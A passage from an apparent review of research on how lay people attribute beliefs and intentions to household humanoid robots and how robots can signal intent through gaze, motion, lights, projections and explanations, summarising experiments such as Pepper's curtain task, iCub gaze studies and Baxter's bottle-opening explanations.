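In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) developed a successor to the original test in two further studies and found that its structure was reliable. This makes it better for comparing people, but it still measures which description they find plausible.

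### The same act by a person and by a robot

Other researchers compare how people explain a robot's act with how they explain the same act by a person. De Graaf and Malle had participants rate how intentional such acts were. According to *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, a review of methods, the ratings for robots closely matched those for humans. Thellman and de Graaf cite the same work in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* as evidence that people explain robots' behavior the way they explain each other's. People explain an intentional act by a reason, such as a belief or desire ("it thought I had finished"), and an accident by a mere cause ("its hand slipped").

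One kind of explanation applies only to the robot, that somebody programmed it to act that way. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025) adopts this category from de Graaf and Malle. People also seem less sure when they explain a robot's behavior. In an experiment that Marchesi and colleagues describe, participants saw pictures and sentences about a person or a humanoid who, for example, made a fantastic cake or burned one. They explained the person's and the humanoid's behavior in similar terms, but were less confident about the humanoid's.

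These similarities may partly come from the test materials. A written description such as "burns the cake" already names an act and its object, while the owner sees only an arm moving over a table and has to work out whether the movement is an act and which object it is moving towards. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* warns that answers about written scenarios and pictures reflect how people think about a behaviour, which may differ from how they react when they see it.

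Levin (2011) asked adults to predict behavior instead of explaining it. They expected a person's actions to depend more on particular objects and kinds of object, and a computer system's to depend more on locations and surface features. Suppose the robot has taken a cup from the left end of the table every evening, but tonight the cup is on the right and a vase is in its usual place. Someone who thinks of the robot as a person will expect it to reach right, for the cup, while someone who thinks of it as a machine may expect it to reach left. If the robot's policy replays positions from its training, it will reach left.

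*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022), the largest survey of this research, reviewed 155 empirical studies. It found that people attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans, and that this pattern appears to depend on whether the machine behaves socially. The person's age and motivation also affect attribution, as do the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. The survey also found that what people report about a robot can conflict with what their non-verbal behaviour or brain activity suggests. For example, an owner might sincerely say that her robot is only a machine, yet move as though it had noticed her.

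### How much a human appearance adds

Kopecka and Such tested the effect of appearance directly by showing 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three robots. They described each robot in the same words, as an autonomous household helper. The robots were Toyota's one-armed Human Support Robot, which scores about 10 out of 100 in a database of robots' human-likeness; Nao, a humanoid that scores 46; and Nadine, a very lifelike humanoid that scores 97. Each participant read about ten chores and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each.

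The researchers classed an explanation as anthropomorphic if it implied a mental capacity such as perceiving, wanting or thinking. They classed 64% of the explanations for the Toyota robot this way, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The trend was statistically significant but weak, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Only four of the 1,800 answers mentioned feelings, and only two mentioned a choice between alternatives. So people seem to expect even a plainly mechanical robot to have some kind of perception and goals, and a human face seems to strengthen this expectation slightly.

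The high starting level partly reflects how the researchers coded the answers. They counted "The fridge was empty" as anthropomorphic because it implies that the robot perceived the fridge. But someone could also explain a thermostat's behavior by saying that the room was cold. Kopecka and Such also suggest that describing the robot as autonomous may have raised the level for all three machines. They contrast their result with an experiment by Martini and colleagues, who asked people directly about robots' minds. In that experiment, people attributed mental capacities only to robots above a certain degree of human-likeness.

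One of Kopecka and Such's smaller findings was that the more human a robot looked, the less often people expected it to explain an act by saying that the user had asked for it. If this holds for real robots, the owner of a very human-looking one may be slower to realise that she needs to change her own instruction, such as "clear the table". The evidence is thin because they ran 20 such correlations on the explanations without correcting for their number, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance alone.

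Pictures may also exaggerate such effects. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports that a robot's behavior and the way researchers described it changed how much mind people saw in it in virtual settings, but not in the real world. Researchers should repeat the appearance experiment with a humanoid in the room.

### What the robot can perceive

To predict an agent from its beliefs, one has to know those beliefs, and many of them come from what it can see and hear. This is easy with another person, since human eyes and ears work in much the same way. Thellman and Ziemke argue in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that it is hard to judge what a robot knows about its surroundings, because most people who deal with a robot don't understand its sensors. They call this difficulty the *perceptual belief problem*.

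*Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) tested how people predict a humanoid's behaviour. In its experiments, 155 people watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid on a wheeled base. An experimenter put a ball in one of two baskets in front of the robot, drew a curtain between the robot and the baskets, and silently moved the ball to the other basket. The experimenter then asked where the ball was, and the robot pointed with one arm. Before the robot moved, an eye tracker recorded which arm the viewer glanced at. A glance towards the original basket meant that the viewer thought the robot had missed the switch.

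When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 viewers who glanced at either arm expected the robot to point to the old basket, as a person would. When the curtain was transparent, four of ten viewers expected it to point to the old basket and six to the new one. They apparently couldn't tell whether a robot can see through clear plastic. In a third version, the containers made distinctive noises, and Thellman and Ziemke conclude that all eight viewers who gave a usable glance assumed the robot could track the ball by sound. But their description of which way those viewers looked is inconsistent, so this result deserves less weight.

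Viewers improved with practice. The researchers staged the videos so that the robot behaved as if it could see through the opaque curtain, or as if it couldn't see through the transparent one. Viewers predicted its behavior correctly 26% of the time on the first trial, 64% on the second, and between 69% and 75% on the next three. They may have correctly worked out what the robot could see, or they may have learned a simple rule, such as "it always points to where the ball is", which would help with baskets and curtains but not in a kitchen. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the viewers never had to predict the robot's behavior in a new kind of scene.

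Telling people about the sensors had a less certain effect. Viewers who first read a short statement about the robot's abilities, for example that it could see through things people can't, predicted correctly 63% of the time, compared with 44% for those who read nothing. The difference was not statistically significant overall, although it was for the opaque curtain. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that verbal information might not help much. That seems too pessimistic, because only about 38% of viewers made a usable glance on a typical trial, which left too little data to detect a moderate benefit.

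### A head turned towards the cup

People are more likely to misjudge what a robot perceives if it has a humanoid body. Liu and colleagues recommend putting a humanoid's cameras at about human eye height, on a neck that can turn and tilt, partly so that people can see where its attention is. On a robot built this way, the direction of the head is good evidence of where the main camera points, but weaker evidence of what the camera captures, and weaker still of how the software interprets the image.

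In the cup example, suppose the robot has picked up the bowl and its head is turned towards the coffee. The owner can see both the bowl and the cup from her chair, but the bowl blocks the robot's camera from seeing the cup. She reasons that the robot is looking at the cup, so it knows the cup is there and will move its arm around it. However, if the software keeps no record of the cup from earlier images, the robot may plan its next movement as though that part of the table were empty and knock the coffee over. The rest of her reasoning was sound, but she wrongly inferred from the robot's face that it knew the cup was there.

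The error can go in other directions too:

| What the owner sees | What the robot's sensors and software register | What she predicts | What may happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the cup | The bowl hides the cup | It will avoid the cup | It knocks the cup over |
| Head turned away | A second camera has the cup in view | It will leave the cup for now | It reaches for the cup |
| Head turned to the cup, nothing in between | A cup, but not the coffee in it | It will see that she hasn't finished | It takes the cup, and may spill it |

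The second case is possible because robots can carry cameras that see all the way around, as Liu and colleagues note, although they favour a forward view for humanoids. In the third, the cameras have a clear view of the cup, but the software fails to register what matters about it. After a few spills, the owner might learn about the first two cases through the kind of practice that helped Pepper's viewers. The third would be harder to learn, since the robot might recognise a full glass of water but miss black coffee in a dark mug.

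### When treating a robot as an agent helps

Marchesi and colleagues see the intentional stance as an effortless and flexible strategy that people can drop when it fails. For current humanoids, it has an advantage over the design stance. Nobody can explain to a guest how a neural network with billions of weights produces a reach, so from the design stance she can predict little more than "it usually clears what's on the table". If she assumes that the robot is trying to clear the table, she can also predict what it will do when somebody adds a fork. A test of how well people read a robot's intentions should include changes of this kind.

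Thellman and de Graaf therefore recommend that robots explain their intentional acts in terms of beliefs and desires, because people already think in those terms and prefer such explanations.

But people also attribute beliefs and motives to a robot that it lacks. Thellman and de Graaf showed 155 participants a video in which a man or woman distracted Pepper and moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot looked away. Nineteen percent explained the robot's behaviour by a belief that the human was deceiving it. Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots work mainly from beliefs about objects and have no functional understanding of other minds. Participants who attributed this suspicion to the robot were also less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a negotiation task.

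Someone who attributes the wrong motive to a robot may correct it in a way that doesn't work. If an owner thinks the robot is taking her cup because it believes she has finished, she will say "I'm still drinking that." This works if the planner can connect the sentence with the cup and change the list of steps. If the policy simply picks up every dish in its camera image, the intentional stance still lets her predict that the robot will take the cup, but her sentence has no effect. She would do better to move the cup or say "only the plates".

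An observer who takes this stance also assumes that the robot is competent, so the stance doesn't help them predict failures like those in Albaba and colleagues' trials. To predict those, they need to know something about the machine, such as that it drops smooth objects. An experienced owner would probably use both stances, predicting the next object from the robot's goal and the likely failures from its record.

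### From questionnaires to predictions

Questionnaires can show which explanations people find natural, how much their answers vary, and whether giving the robot a new face or voice changes those answers. But they can't show whether anyone reads a robot correctly, because there is usually no correct answer to compare with. For example, nobody can check whether iCub was "really" curious in a photograph. Datteri (2026) adds that the questionnaires measure only half of Dennett's idea, because they record whether people attribute mental states to a robot but not whether they also think it rational. Unless people assume the robot is rational, they can't predict what it will do from its beliefs and desires.

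People's explanations of behaviour can also differ from their predictions. Harris (2020) found that people anthropomorphised non-human agents more when explaining harmful acts than helpful ones, but more when predicting helpful acts than harmful ones. A designer who knows how an owner would explain a robot spilling coffee therefore can't assume that the owner would have used the same ideas to predict the spill. Questionnaires could be improved, but that wouldn't remove this difficulty. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for valid and reliable self-report measures of the minds people attribute to humanoids and kept only 11. These instruments usually treated mind attribution as one factor among others.

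The question is more urgent for robots that speak through language models. The experiments above used photographs, short texts and staged videos, not robots that could hold a conversation. Kopecka and Such, who collected their data in November 2023, list ChatGPT-like conversation among the influences that researchers still need to study. Social behaviour appears to affect how much mind people attribute to a robot, so fluent speech will probably lead them to attribute more. It may also make the perceptual belief problem worse. If a robot says "I can see you're enjoying your coffee", its owner may assume that the program moving its arm has detected the coffee, which may be false if a separate model produced the sentence.

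Recent work hasn't checked for this kind of mismatch. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) assessed eight studies of how people and robots interpret each other's mental states. All eight involved human judgments, but none examined whether what people were told or inferred matched the robot's internal reasoning. One of them, by Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, found that language models reasoned unreliably about people's mental states. A robot that talks convincingly about what its owner knows could therefore lead even more people to make the mistake that 19% made about Pepper.

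Researchers could adapt the curtain experiment to test this. They could put a talking humanoid at a real table, block its camera on half the trials, and ask people each time what its hand will do next. They could compare the answers with what the robot does to see whether people predict its actions better or worse when it talks.

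## Experiments on movement, gaze, light and displays as signals of intent

In most experiments on signals, people watch a robot that is about to do one of a few things and predict which it will do. The experimenters chose the action in advance, so they can mark each prediction right or wrong.

### Legible reaches in front of viewers

Dragan and colleagues tested their distinction between legible and predictable movement on 432 people recruited online. Participants watched videos in which a moving point, the robot HERB or a person reached for one of two objects placed close together. Each made one efficient reach and one exaggerated reach, and the exaggerated reach scored as more legible on the observer formula.

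Some viewers had to stop the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, then name it. A wrong answer scored zero and a right one scored more the earlier it came, so the score combines speed and accuracy. Efficient reaches averaged 5.73 and exaggerated ones 6.75, while guessing at random moments would have scored 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but accounted for only 2% of the variation in scores. One reason may be that HERB's two reaches were similar, with formula values of 0.63 and 0.67. On the other hand, the researchers had slowed the videos down, and the viewers had nothing else to do. An owner at the table would have only a second or two and might be talking to somebody.

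Other viewers drew the path they expected, watched the reach and rated how well the two matched. For the point and the person, the efficient reach matched expectations better, as the theory predicts. For HERB, the only physical robot of the three, the exaggerated reach matched at least as well.

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested how much to exaggerate a movement so that viewers can tell its goal. They showed a point moving on a screen along seven paths, from the most efficient to a very wide one, and collected 297 usable answers. Scores rose up to the fourth path and then levelled off. Another 90 people saw only the first half of a movement and had to guess the goal. They were more confident and more often right with the fourth path than with either extreme. Designers could therefore test several amounts of exaggeration on viewers to find a useful one, though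 the best amount for a point on a screen probably isn't the best for a robot arm.

In *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2018), 18 people had to act on their guesses about a robot's intent, rather than just stop a video when they had a guess. Each person shared a cup-pouring task with the robot. The person chose a cup first, and the robot had to take a different one. The robot then chose a bin to pour into, and the person had to work out which one and use it too. In half the conditions, the robot tracked the person's hand, in a coloured glove, to guess the cup early; in the other half, it waited until the person had taken the cup. The robot also moved either efficiently or legibly, and everyone tried all four combinations.

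Participants rated the team's fluency and the robot's contribution, capability and legibility higher when the robot moved legibly. These ratings are subjective, but the objective result was that the effect of legible motion on how much the two partners moved at the same time depended on whether the robot was also reading the person's hand. This supports testing both directions together, as a bidirectional relationship requires. Chang and colleagues also noticed that people tried to keep in step with the robot instead of finishing quickly, so a participant could have understood the robot sooner without completing the task any faster.

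### What robots signal, and from where

Reaching is one of many ways a robot can signal its intent. Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023), in *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, reviewed 77 papers and found 172 separate signals, which they sorted into four types. The examples in the table apply these types to the table-clearing robot.

| Type | What it conveys | Example | Signals |
|---|---|---|---|
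| Motion | Where the robot will move, or what it will do to an object | A spot of light on the cup it will lift next | 93 |
| State | The robot's own condition, or what it has detected | An outline around each dish it has recognised | 39 |
| Instruction | What it needs a person to do | "Please move your chair" | 27 |
| Attention | That people should look at the robot or at something else | A chime before the arm moves | 13 |

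Some state signals show what a robot has detected around it, which could help correct false beliefs about what it sees. If the robot outlined the bowl and both plates but not the cup, the owner would know before the arm moved that her coffee was at risk. Only 12 of the 172 signals were of this kind.

Most signals came from the robot, 50 from its own body and 64 from added devices such as lights, screens and projectors. Another 50 came through something people wore or held, and eight came from equipment elsewhere in the room.

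The review also shows that little of this research concerns humanoids at home. Eleven of the papers used humanoids, often fixed in place, and five were set in a home. More than half the signals were for somebody supervising the robot, and 23 were for bystanders. Nearly every paper studied one robot with one person, which leaves out common household situations such as several people eating dinner together.

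### Eyes that move before the arm

Dragan and colleagues cropped the human actor's head out of their 2013 videos so that viewers couldn't use the eyes as a cue. Duarte, Raković and colleagues (2018), in *Action Anticipation*, measured how much the eyes add. They filmed a person picking up a ball and either placing it in front of one of three people or handing it to one of them, for six possible actions. They then showed 55 viewers clips that stopped after the eyes moved, after the head turned or after the arm started moving.

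Viewers picked the right action from the eyes alone half the time, against 17% by chance. They got the direction right 85% of the time (33% by chance), but correctly distinguished placing from giving only 60% of the time (50% by chance), because most assumed the actor would place the ball. Similarly, the robot's glance at the cup would suggest to its owner that its next action involves the cup, but she might not know whether the robot will lift it or steer around it.

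Duarte and colleagues next programmed the iCub humanoid to coordinate its eyes, head and arm in a similar way, and showed clips of it to 20 other viewers. The viewers were almost always right when they could see both the eyes and the head. Blurring the eyes lowered their accuracy by about five percentage points. Blurring the whole head, which left only the arm visible, lowered it to below 85%, and viewers also had to wait for the arm to move.

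The viewers found iCub easier to read than the person, but the robot had an advantage. When the first clips stopped, iCub's black eyes had visibly moved in its white face, while the actor's eyes had not yet visibly moved. Duarte and colleagues also argue that exaggerated arm movements would work poorly with six goals. The example of three cups in a row suggests this is plausible, but they didn't test exaggerated reaches.

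Head movement can also save time when a robot speaks. In *Advantages of Multimodal versus Verbal-Only Robot-to-Human Communication* (2023), a small humanoid directed people to objects. People looked at the right object 0.8 to 1 second sooner when the robot turned its head and pointed as well as speaking than when it only spoke, a difference that is a large part of the time a reach takes.

The evidence on handovers is less clear. *Directing Attention Through Gaze Hints Improves Task Solving in Human–Humanoid Interaction* reports that Moon and colleagues found that a robot's gaze improved handover timing. According to Duarte and colleagues, people did not reach faster when the robot's gaze switched from their face to the handover point, although they liked it better. The two summaries may refer to different gaze patterns.

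### When the gaze is wrong

People follow a robot's gaze even when it points the wrong way. In *Gaze Cueing and the Role of Presence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Friebe, Malinovská and colleagues (2022) found that participants responded more slowly when a robot looked at the wrong target than at the right one.

Perez-Osorio, Wiese and colleagues (2026), in *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action*, measured how a robot's gaze affected people's decisions. Forty-nine people sat opposite the iCub robot and sorted cubes into two containers by comparing two coloured bars. Before each choice, the robot turned its head and eyes towards one of the containers. It indicated the correct one on 80% of trials for one group and on 50%, chance level, for the other.

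On easy trials people ignored the robot and made errors 3% to 5% of the time. The hard trials were different:

| Robot's gaze | Errors when the gaze was right | Errors when the gaze was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time | 16% | 31% |
| Right 50% of the time | 20% | 22% |

People learned how far to rely on the robot, and those with the more reliable one made more errors when its gaze was wrong. When the gaze was right, the two groups did not differ significantly. Weighting the errors by how often each case occurred gives an overall error rate of about 19% for the group with the more reliable robot and 21% for the other, a small gain. A signal that is right four times in five may therefore mislead an uncertain person without helping much overall.

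In a second experiment, 39 people heard a sentence about wanting a drink or doing the laundry, saw iCub look at a bottle of juice or fabric softener, and then had to identify a letter that appeared under one of the bottles. The robot's gaze sped up their responses only when it looked at the bottle that suited the sentence. So an owner who expects the robot to fetch plates may make little use of an early glance at her cup, even though a glance she didn't expect would be the most informative.

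Neither experiment asked people to predict the robot's next action. In the first, the robot's gaze suggested where to put a cube. In the second, Perez-Osorio and colleagues chose which bottle iCub would hand over without regard to where it had looked. The results show how gaze affects people's choices and attention, but not whether people can read a robot's intention from it.

### A light strip against a small humanoid

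In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of signalling from the same wheeled, non-humanoid base. One used the base's built-in LED strip. The other used a NAO, a small humanoid mounted on top as a kind of driver, which gestured, turned its head and usually spoke.

| Message | Light strip | NAO |
|---|---|---|
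| Idle | Steady green pulse | Sits down |
| Attention | White, pulsing twice a second | Waves and says it needs assistance |
| Left turn | Yellow light sweeping along the strip | Looks and points left, says "Turning left" |
| Error | Red, pulsing once a second | Shakes its head, crosses its arms, says something went wrong |
| Blocked path | Red, pulsing once a second | Looks and points at the obstacle, asks people to clear it |

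The researchers first showed videos of 5 to 20 seconds to 100 people recruited at an industrial fair, in public places in Munich and on social media; 97 passed the attention checks. They then repeated the study with 139 visitors to the Deutsches Museum in Munich, who watched the real robot in groups of 5 to 30. Without having been taught the signals, participants chose the meaning of each message from six options and rated how hard it was to understand.

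| Message | Recognised from NAO | Recognised from lights |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 85% | 39% |
| Error | 91% | 77% |
| Turn | 77% | 33% |

These figures combine the two settings. People most often misread the lights for a turn and for attention. The turn signal, a sweeping yellow light, was modelled on a car's indicators, which drivers interpret with the help of lanes, junctions and years of practice. People understood red for an error far better, presumably because they know it from other machines. NAO's 14-point lead for errors was statistically significant, although Schreiter and colleagues conclude that the two methods were equally effective at signalling them.

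NAO's advantage comes partly from speech, since a robot that says "Turning left" has nearly stated the correct answer option. The researchers tested NAO without speech only for the blocked path. With speech, 54% of participants took the message as an error. Without it, 28% did, and some thought NAO was asking for attention. With the red light, 77% chose error. This doesn't show that the light was the best signal, because a blocked path was not among the six answer options, and somebody who chose "tried to get attention" after NAO's request for help had arguably understood it. The red light was also the same for both faults, so someone who correctly read it as an error still couldn't tell that moving the obstacle would solve the problem.

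Across all messages, the average share of correct answers was 65% online and 35% in the museum, and recognition of the light signals fell most. Noise, distraction and poor viewing angles probably contributed, although the two groups of people also differed. The size of the drop is less certain than its direction, because the averages don't seem to fit the results for single messages. NAO's three recognition rates average 84%, but its average across all messages was 55%. Either people understood its remaining messages very poorly or the averages count answers differently. Even so, humanoid signals tested only on video will probably be understood less well in a kitchen.

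### Paths and arrows in the room

A light on the robot doesn't point at anything, so the observer has to connect it with a place. Projecting the signal onto the floor or table removes this step. In an online study with 229 people, *Nonverbal Motion Legibility Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* compared arrows projected by a mobile robot with flashing lights. Pascher and colleagues report that people found the arrows easier to understand and more socially acceptable.

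Augmented-reality headsets, which overlay graphics on the wearer's view of the room, can show a robot's whole path. In an experiment that the review describes, Tsamis and colleagues drew a robot arm's planned path as a line of small spheres and marked the space the arm might occupy with a transparent red sphere. People completed the task more efficiently, interrupted the work less and felt safer. Gu and colleagues showed the planned direction with an arrow and also found gains in efficiency and perceived safety. Walker and colleagues tested several headset displays for a drone, and one that resembled a focusing eye significantly improved people's understanding of where the drone was going.

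Such displays could suit a VLA because it already outputs a short path. Software could draw each chunk of movement in the owner's headset to show her where the hand is about to go, though the whole-body controller might change that movement. To show where the cup would end up, the display would also need the planner's next step, which the arm might not follow.

Knowing where a robot will go also doesn't guarantee that people get out of its way. Aubert and colleagues had a person and a humanoid take objects from the same three bins. Displays showed which bin the robot would use next, and people understood its intention best when they could see both the display and the robot's movement. But the displays did not significantly reduce the number of physical conflicts. People may have noticed the displays too late or been looking at their own work.

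Position also matters for simple signals. When LeMasurier and colleagues compared ways for a humanoid to signal that it was about to move, people found an LED bracelet close to the workspace the most noticeable and least confusing. The LEDs showed when the robot would start moving but not what it would reach for. In an experiment by Che and colleagues, a vibrating bracelet on a person's wrist conveyed more clearly than legible motion alone that a mobile robot planned to avoid them. Such a bracelet could help someone facing away from the robot, but not a guest who isn't wearing one.

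### Comparing the channels

Few experiments compare all these channels on one task, so the comparison below rests partly on inference.

| Channel | How early it informs | Goals it can separate | Learning needed | Reaches bystanders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated reach | During the reach | Few; tests mostly used two | None, unless the movement looks odd | Yes, if they can see the arm |
| Eyes and head | Before the arm moves | Six places and actions in one test | Little, but people must learn how reliable it is | Yes, if they can see the face |
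| Coloured lights | Before or during movement | A few states; poor for direction | Yes, except for familiar colours | Yes, but many misread them |
| Short spoken announcement | Before movement, after a second or two of speech | As many as it can name clearly | Only the language | Yes, within earshot |
| Projection | Before movement | As many as it can mark separately | Little for arrows | Yes, if the surface is visible |
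| Headset display | Before movement, with the whole known path | Many | The device and its symbols | No |
| Vibrating bracelet | Before movement | One or a few alerts | Yes | No |

A spot of light projected onto the cup looks like the best single signal. The owner and her guests could all see it before the robot moved, and it would distinguish the cup from a bowl ten centimetres away, which a turn of the head might not. It would fail on a crowded or brightly lit table, or when nobody was looking. Saying "I'm taking the cup" would work in those cases, but announcing every plate would soon become annoying, so the robot could speak only when somebody may still be using the object.

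Combining signals usually helps. Staudte and Crocker found that people understood a robot well when it looked at the object it was describing. In Mullen and colleagues' experiment, a headset display and a vibrating bracelet worked better together than either did alone. But the signals have to agree, because if the robot looks at the bowl while projecting a spot on the cup, the owner has to decide which signal to believe.

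### A body that balances and a head that sees

An arm bolted to a bench can swing wide of an object without losing its balance, but a standing humanoid has to keep its centre of mass over its feet. If a 40-kilogram robot moves a 3-kilogram pot an extra 15 centimetres to the side to make its destination clearer, the pot alone shifts their combined centre of mass by about one centimetre (3 × 0.15 / 43). The robot could probably stay balanced with both feet planted. In mid-step, with one foot on the floor, one centimetre is a considerable part of the margin for balance, and a fast movement adds to the disturbance.

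The whole-body controller may also respond to the exaggeration by leaning the torso the other way, which may undo some of the clarity the detour was meant to add. A humanoid therefore needs a tighter limit on exaggeration than one based only on the observer's expectations, and the limit has to change with the robot's stance and load. This limit cannot be derived from the 2013 studies because none of their characters had to balance.

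Turning a head shifts much less weight and gives people a cue earlier. iCub kept most of its advantage when the researchers blurred its eyes, which is encouraging for humanoids with a movable head but a blank visor. But the head usually carries cameras, so the robot also turns it to see. A robot that looks down to check its footing, or across the room because somebody has spoken, gives people the same cue as one about to reach. If designers turn the head purely as a signal, they may point the main camera away from what the hand is doing.

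Some could avoid this by drawing eyes on a screen and moving them separately from the cameras, so that the eyes could look at the next object while the cameras watched the hand. But people would then form more false beliefs about what the robot had seen, such as thinking it had noticed a child. Designers would have to choose whether the eyes show where the robot is looking or what it will do next, and keep to that choice, because people can't learn a cue whose meaning changes.

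### Scripted goals

In nearly all these experiments, a person chose the robot's goal and then programmed a signal to match. Duarte and colleagues set iCub's eyes to look where the ball would go. Schreiter and colleagues had an operator steer the base and trigger the messages by remote control, so the message "Turning left" was always true. Perez-Osorio and colleagues made some signals wrong, and chose which ones and how often. This is a sensible way to test a signal because viewers' mistakes must then come from the signal, not the robot.

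A learned policy provides no such script. Suppose the planner's next step is "bowl to sink" and the robot projects a spot on the bowl, but a shadow causes the VLA to move the arm towards the cup. The owner would read the signal correctly but predict the wrong action, and she might have done better by watching the arm. The sorting experiment suggests that she is also more likely to trust the spot if it has been right all week. The recognition rate for each of these channels is therefore an upper limit on how well people could read the robot through that channel alone. The real rate also depends on how often the signal matches the movement.

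Researchers could measure this by running the same experiments on a robot controlled by a learned policy. On each trial, they would have to record whether the signal was correct, so that they could tell whether people had misread the light or the light had been wrong. They could also move the cup or change the instruction between trials to see whether the signal changes when the robot's behaviour does.

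## Experiments on explaining robot decisions to lay users

A spot of light on a cup can show that a robot will take it next, but not why. If the cup's owner doesn't want it taken and the robot explains, "You asked me to clear the table", she can see that she needs to change her instruction. Researchers have tested whether explanations like this help people with no training in robotics, and the results depend a good deal on how they define help.

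### Four effects to keep apart

An explanation may affect the owner in four ways. She may simply like it (*satisfaction*), and it may make her more confident in the robot (*trust*). It may help her say what the robot will do next (*correct prediction*), which is the closest of the four to reading an intention. It may also help her let the robot carry on when it is right and stop it when it is wrong (*correct reliance*). A questionnaire can measure satisfaction and trust, but measuring reliance requires a robot that is sometimes wrong.

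An explanation can increase people's trust in a robot without helping them judge when to rely on it. Suppose a robot picks the right object 80% of the time, and its owner accepts 70% of its choices whether they are right or wrong. She decides correctly in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. If a persuasive explanation leads her to accept 90% of all choices, she decides correctly in 74% of cases but rejects only 10% of the wrong choices, down from 30%. If an explanation instead helps her distinguish right choices from wrong ones, so that she accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, she decides correctly in 86% of cases. She might report the same trust after either explanation, so researchers need to measure separately how often people follow a robot when it is right and when it is wrong.

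### The robot that opened medicine bottles

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared several explanations of the same robot's behaviour and measured how much people trusted the robot and how well they predicted its actions. The robot, Baxter, has two arms and an upper body roughly like a humanoid's, but it sits on a mobile base and doesn't have to balance on legs. It learned to open medicine bottles, some with safety caps, from 64 human demonstrations. The demonstrators wore a glove that recorded forces as well as hand positions, because video doesn't show whether a hand is pressing down on a cap as it twists.

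The robot learned two models from these recordings. The first was a grammar of actions, which captured the order in which people grasped, pushed, twisted and pulled. Given the steps so far, it assigned a probability to each possible next step. The second was a neural network that predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. A combined planner chose the action *a* that maximised

P(*a* | actions so far, current forces, grammar)

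The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times, including two bottles that were not in the demonstrations. The combined planner succeeded significantly more often than either model alone. The two models did not differ significantly overall, but the force model did better on the hardest bottle, which the robot had to pinch at particular points.

For the human experiment, Edmonds and colleagues divided 150 psychology students into five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to. One group saw only the videos. A second also saw a live display of the plan, drawn from the grammar, and a third saw a picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force increased. A fourth saw both displays. After each video, the fifth read a short summary of why the robot had succeeded or failed.

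Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new, successful attempt on the same bottle without any explanation, and chose the robot's next action from eight options at each step. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

| Explanation | Trust rating | Correct predictions |
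|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Live forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Written summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Live plan | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Live plan and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

People who read the written summary predicted the robot's actions significantly better than those who had no explanation, but they didn't trust the robot more. A designer who chose explanations by their trust ratings would therefore have rejected the summary. The live plan improved both prediction and trust, and the live forces improved neither significantly.

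Edmonds and colleagues also found a gap between what made the robot perform well and what made people trust it. Force information helped the robot open bottles, but adding it to the display of the plan raised trust by less than one point. A plausible explanation is that a robot can use small changes in force that mean nothing to somebody watching colours on a gripper. But the evidence for the gap is weaker than it first appears, because trust did not differ significantly between the group that saw forces and the group that saw the plan. Edmonds and colleagues infer the gap because only the plan group differed significantly from the group with no explanation. They also excluded 13 recruits who failed a test of their understanding of the force display, and a household would probably include some people like them.

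Every group saw the robot succeed once and fail once, yet showing the live plan and forces together raised trust by 11 points. The experiment can't show whether this higher trust better matched the robot's reliability, because nobody had to decide whether to rely on it. Edmonds and colleagues treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, but better prediction can lower trust, as when an owner correctly predicts that her robot will drop a cup.

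The prediction results are more useful for judging whether people can read a robot's intentions. Participants had to predict without the displays, so they must have learned something from them. They may have remembered only the sequence of steps, which would have been enough. A harder test would have changed the cap and asked what the robot would do.

The written summary was also at a disadvantage because Edmonds and colleagues wrote it themselves and showed it after the video, while the displays of plan and forces ran alongside the video. A sentence spoken during the movement might earn more trust. A current humanoid could produce such a sentence from its planner's list of steps, but its VLA has no grammar with named actions to display.

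### Feeling that one understands

*Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), a study from outside robotics, shows how much the choice of measure matters. In the study, 213 people adjusted a simulated egg cooker to produce a soft-boiled egg. Software recommended settings by Bayesian optimisation, which tries some settings, models how the others would perform and uses the model to choose what to try next. Participants cooked three eggs with only the recommendations and another three with an added explanation of which settings to change and within what range. A third of them saw the explanation as a bar chart, a third as rules and a third as sentences.

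Participants cooked 29% of the eggs perfectly without explanations and 54% with them. Their total trust scores rose from 60.2 to 62.8 with the chart, from 56.4 to 59.9 with rules and from 59.3 to 60.9 with sentences. But on the trust questionnaire's section on understanding and predictability, the average across all three formats stayed at 3.3 out of 5.

People may still have understood more than before. On two separate questions, their ratings rose from 3.38 to 3.92 for understanding the recommendations and from 3.12 to 3.70 for understanding the cooker. Whether understanding went up or stayed flat therefore depended on how the researchers asked about it. Chakraborty and colleagues note that people may have felt they understood because they were getting better results. The explanations also always came in the second half, so practice may account for some of the gains.

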